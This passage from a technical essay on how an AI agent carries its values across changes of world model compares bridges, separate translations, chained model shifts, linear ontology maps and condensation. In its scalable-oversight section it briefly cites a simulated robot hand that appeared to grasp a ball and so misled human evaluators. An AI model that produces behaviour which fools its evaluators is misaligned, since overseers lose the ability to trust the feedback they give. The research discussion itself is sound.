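An agent that looks for the shortest V separately for each value has no such guarantee. At the pumping station, p and r are the old features for the two full tanks, and the overlap contains the states 0000, 1000, 0100 and 1110. For each of five old values, the table gives the shortest formula that fits it on those states.

| Old value | Shortest translation | Bits | State 1100 | State 0010 |
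|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | a | 3 | true | false |
| r | b | 3 | true | false |
| p AND r | c | 3 | false | true |
| p OR r | OR a b | 9 | true | false |
| exactly one of p and r | AND OR a b NOT c | 18 | true | false |

In state 1100, the agent counts each tank as full, but it doesn't count both as full and instead counts exactly one as full. In state 0010, it counts neither tank as full, yet it counts both as full because the lamp is lit.

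Because of these contradictions, two programmers with the same goal can get agents that behave differently if they write the goal differently. If both want one point for each full tank, one could write p + r and the other (p AND r) + (p OR r), which are equal in every old state. If the agent translates each term separately, the first version becomes a + b, which gives 2 points in state 1100 and none in 0010. The second becomes c + (a OR b), which gives 1 point in each state.

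In the patient example, though, the conjunction should fail, because state 1100 is a patient who has both signs of recovery but is still ill. "Both signs are present" and "the patient has recovered" were the same function in the old model, so a bridge must keep them the same. A bridge preserves accidental relations like this one as well as definitions. The agent could treat the two kinds differently only if the programmer marked which relations were definitions, and a table of old utilities doesn't contain that information.

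### When one bridge costs less than many translations

For m values, the bridge and the old definitions together take K(φ) + K(U₁) + … + K(Uₘ) bits. Separate translations take the sum of their own lengths. If an old definition averages u bits and a separate translation averages v, the bridge is cheaper when

m > K(φ) / (v − u)

If v is no larger than u, using the bridge never makes the total description shorter. This is the case at the pumping station, where the five translations in the table take 36 bits, while the bridge and the old definitions take 6 + 48 = 54 bits.

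The bridge is more likely to be the shorter option in a larger model. Suppose there are twenty old features, each symbol takes 5 bits, and each feature needs a 50-bit formula in the new model. The bridge then takes 1,000 bits. Each value is a conjunction of two old features, so its old definition takes 15 bits. Translating a value separately takes 105 bits if the translation contains the formulas for both features, or perhaps 35 if a shortcut like the lamp happens to fit the overlap.

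| Number of values | Bridge and old definitions | Separate, without shortcuts | Separate, with 35-bit shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,015 | 105 | 35 |
| 12 | 1,180 | 1,260 | 420 |
| 51 | 1,765 | 5,355 | 1,785 |
| 190 | 3,850 | 19,950 | 6,650 |

The bridge becomes the shorter option at the twelfth value if there are no shortcuts, but only at the fifty-first if there are. An overlap too small to rule out shortcuts therefore also makes the bridge look like the worse choice.

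An agent with a single simple goal gains little from a state mapping. It would translate twenty features and use only two, and it has no second value that could contradict the first. Translating only the two features it needs would take 115 bits, 10 more than translating the goal directly. But few goals that people would give a machine contain only one value. "Fill the tanks without flooding the road" contains two, and the agent needs "full" to mean the same thing in both.

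### Translating all the values together

Supporters of the shortest-utility rule can reply that the agent should translate all its values at once, in one program that defines any shared part only once. In the larger model, this removes many shortcuts. A conjunction of two features takes 105 bits to translate alone, so a 35-bit shortcut is much shorter. Once the program contains translations of the features themselves, the conjunction adds only 15 bits, which is less than the shortcut would add.

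The joint program still uses a shortcut that is shorter than the old definition. At the pumping station, the program needs a for p and b for r. It could then write "both tanks are full" as AND a b, at 9 bits, or as c, the lamp, at 3 bits. It uses the lamp because that is shorter, so sharing parts makes no difference.

Joint translation is close to a bridge if no two old states have the same list of values. If it also gives every new state a list that belonged to some old state, the agent can define φ(s) as the old state with that list. On the overlap, this gives φ(s) = q(s), so φ is an admissible bridge.

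At the pumping station, the old lists for p, r and "p AND r" were 000, 100, 010 and 111. The lamp's translation gives state 1100 the list 110. No old state had that list, so the translation doesn't correspond to any bridge. If a designer forbade such lists, the agent would be choosing among bridges. It would still minimise the combined length of the translated values instead of the length of φ, and it still wouldn't test predictions.

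Forbidding unfamiliar lists would also remove the main attraction of translating utility directly, because an agent whose old model stopped at nine items could no longer value a tenth. To keep that ability, supporters have to allow some new lists and exclude others. They could require "both tanks are full" to remain a conjunction while dropping "at most nine", but they can't determine which relations to keep from length alone.

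### Several changes of model in a row

If φ₁ maps the states of a second model to the first and φ₂ maps the states of a third to the second, applying φ₂ and then φ₁ maps the states of the third model to the first. The agent can therefore keep its original utility function through any number of model changes. Describing the combined map takes at most K(φ₁) + K(φ₂) bits plus a constant, and sometimes far fewer. For example, dividing a position by a thousand and rounding up, twice, is the same as dividing by a million and rounding up once.

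Errors can also add up. Suppose the old model records positions to the nearest hundred metres, the second to the nearest ten and the third to the nearest metre. Each bridge rounds to the nearest position in the coarser model. Position 446 becomes 450 and then 500, which is wrong even though each step rounded correctly. A direct bridge would map it to 400. If each of ten bridges misplaces 1% of the states that reach it, the combined bridge can misplace almost 10%.

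A series of model changes can also hide uncertainty about the goal. In an example from Armstrong's formalism, a robot trains in an environment where every red object is a cube and every blue object is an egg. Its first model contains only colour, and its reward counts red objects. Later the robot meets objects that combine these features differently, and it acquires a model that includes shape.

| Order of events | After the first change | After the second change |
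|---|---|---|
| Mixed objects, then shape | "Red" is the only simple reward | "Red" is still the only simple reward |
| Shape, then mixed objects | "Red" and "cube" both fit and never disagree | "Red" and "cube" disagree about red eggs and blue cubes |
| Both at once | (no second change) | "Red" and "cube" disagree about red eggs and blue cubes |

In the first row, the reward has a natural refactoring at each of two steps, but in the last row, where the robot goes directly from the same first model to the same final one, there is no single natural refactoring. The robot in the first row received no extra evidence about what its programmers wanted. At the first step it could describe objects only by colour, so it guessed that red eggs counted and blue cubes did not. At the second step it treated those guesses as known values, which ruled out "cube".

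Armstrong therefore advises going back each time to the model of the training environment and looking for splintering from there, instead of starting from the last refactoring. To do this, the agent has to keep its original model and training data. It should discard only its own extrapolations and keep any answers that people gave along the way. If someone saw a red egg after the first change and said that it counted, that answer is evidence for "red", and discarding it would reopen a settled question.

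Chaining bridges between models can hide the same ambiguity. The shape model maps to the wider colour model by dropping shape, and that model maps to the original by keeping colour. In a direct mapping from the shape model to the original, "red" and "cube" are equally short candidates for the old feature "red", and both fit every training object. A test against observations would choose colour if the old model linked that feature to a colour camera. The test would identify what the old feature represented, but not whether the programmers really wanted cubes.

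In slides on generalised models, Armstrong represents a change of model by a relation r, which links each old environment to any number of new ones. For any set A of old environments, the new model must give the linked set r(A) at least as much probability as the old model gave A, and the same condition applies in reverse. Two such changes in a row always make another one, because the inequalities chain together:

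Q₀(A) ≤ Q₁(r(A)) ≤ Q₂(r′(r(A)))

Naturalness doesn't carry over from one shift to the next in this way. It depends on which reward functions are simple in terms of the model's features, and Armstrong lists poor integration of features as a weakness of this version of the formalism.

### One linear map for many reward functions

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a map that carries a whole family of reward functions between two sets of features. Lang and Forré want to learn from human feedback even when people misunderstand what an AI system did. For example, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball.

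What Lang and Forré call an ontology is a function λ that gives each trajectory ξ, or whole history of states and actions, a list of feature strengths. A "reward object" R has one number for each feature, and the value of a trajectory is the weighted sum

G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ)(ω) · R(ω)

where ω runs over the features. If a second model has its own list of strengths λ̂(ξ), a linear ontology translation from it is a linear map Ψ with

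Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) for every possible trajectory ξ

In one of their examples, a child called Alice judges stories by rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons, with weights of −2, 2, 1 and −1. Suppose a machine's model divides scariness into menace and gore, and Ψ adds the two together. Running the map backwards (using its transpose) converts Alice's weights into −2, 2, 1, 1 and −1 for the machine's model. For a story with non-linearity 1, menace 2, gore 1 and one moral lesson, both sets of weights give a score of 4. The same map would also carry over the different weights of a child who hated scary stories.

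Their Theorem 3.5 also requires Ψ to translate what people believe. When the machine's model gives the strengths that a person perceives in an observation, Ψ must convert them into the person's own terms. The machine's model then "covers" the person's, which means that for every reward object the person might have, the machine's model has one that gives the same values to all trajectories and the same feedback on all observations. If the person's model allows every reward object, covering also guarantees that such a Ψ exists.

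Each model may limit which reward objects are valid, but the theorem as printed omits the condition that the translated ones must be valid in the machine's model. If that model allowed only zero weights, the machine could not represent Alice's tastes even if a perfect Ψ existed. The condition is always met if the machine's model allows all weights.

The lengths work out much as they did for bridges. With 10 human features and 1,000 machine features, the map has 10,000 entries. Each reward function then needs 10 numbers instead of 1,000, so using the map takes fewer numbers in total once there are at least eleven reward functions. Ten independent reward functions, translated separately, would already determine the whole map. Linear maps also chain well, because multiplying two of them gives a single map that doesn't involve the features in between. Lang and Forré show that their models and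 the maps between them form a category, so a chain of exact maps is exact.

Requiring the relation to be linear is restrictive. At the pumping station, the only weighted sum of a, b and c that matches "both tanks are full" on the overlap is c, the lamp. The lamp is wrong in state 1100, so no exact linear translation exists. Adding "a and b both hold" as a feature makes one possible, but the agent can't distinguish this feature from the lamp on the overlap. The definition requires agreement on every possible trajectory, but an agent in the middle of an ontological shift can check only the trajectories it understands.

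The paper is theoretical. Lang and Forré hope that large AI models already contain features from which people's concepts can be derived linearly. They cite work on sparse autoencoders, which map a language model's internal activity to features that people can interpret, but they don't test whether such features cover anyone's values.

### Concepts that later models must contain

Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee that a bridge exists covers only concepts that explain everything two observables share and can be worked out from either observable alone. In practice, these conditions usually hold only approximately, and for many pairs of observables no such concept exists.

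The guarantee tolerates small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two rounds of 1,000 flips. The same side will usually win both rounds, and knowing the second round leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side won the first. The theorem's bound is twice this figure, so any model that explains both rounds, such as one that uses the coin's bias, leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winning side.

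The guarantee applies directly between the original model and any later one that meets the conditions, which helps an agent that changes its model repeatedly. If the agent instead relied on a chain of ten translations, each losing up to 0.12 bits, the total loss could reach 1.2 bits. Recording which side won takes only one bit, so the chain would guarantee nothing. The direct bound stays at 0.12 bits however many models came in between, which is another reason to follow Armstrong's advice.

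The models need to agree only about the two observables. Newtonian and relativistic physics differ about fast particles, but a concept defined over slow objects can still qualify. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this test to check whether their concepts will carry over into theories nobody has thought of yet. The test would be less useful at the pumping station. "Both tanks are full" fails it across the two tanks, because one tank's state doesn't reveal the other's. It could pass for observations made now and an hour later, but so could "the lamp is lit", and the theorem doesn't distinguish the two claims as long as they always agree.

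Condensation, a theory that Eisenstat published in 2025, deals with whole systems of concepts. As *Elementary condensation* summarises it, any two agents that divide up the same data well enough will agree on the concepts in it. The theory scores a description by how much of it one has to read to answer a given set of questions. If several values depend on temperature, a description scores better when it stores the temperature once, as the joint translation above does. Merging everything into one compressed block scores badly, because answering a question about a single value means reading the whole block.

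*Research directions in condensation*, a 2026 post, gives conditions for an "almost perfect" condensation. The number of concepts must be limited. Any large enough selection of the observations a concept affects must be enough to recover that concept almost exactly. Roughly speaking, concepts must also be nearly independent of one another, given the broader concepts above them. Concepts are "well separated" if no two of them affect almost the same observations. What we can conclude about two such descriptions of the same observations depends on whether their concepts are well separated.

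| Well separated | How the concepts correspond |
|---|---|
| In both descriptions | One to one |
| In one description | Single concepts in one match groups of concepts in the other |
| In neither | A small set of concepts in each description determines any concept in the other |

The post outlines these results without proofs, and its main example is artificial. In that example, the concepts are the biases of a set of dice, and each observation is the sum of two rolls. With enough observations of each die, one can recover every bias, so two good descriptions should match die for die.

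Two models of a random walk may have no exact counterparts for each other's variables. Suppose one model stores a walker's position at step 500 and another stores it at steps 498 and 502. If the walker moves one unit left or right each step, the second model gives its position at step 500 to within two units, compared with a typical distance of about 22 units from the start. According to the post, similar problems are likely with visual scenes, where a tree and its larger branches affect many of the same points in the image.

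The last row of the table means that an agent's simple old value may become a function of several new variables. If each variable had to be expressed in terms of three new ones at every change of model, five changes could turn one variable into a function of 3⁵, or 243, variables. Comparing the first and last models directly would avoid that growth, as long as both were good condensations of the same observations.
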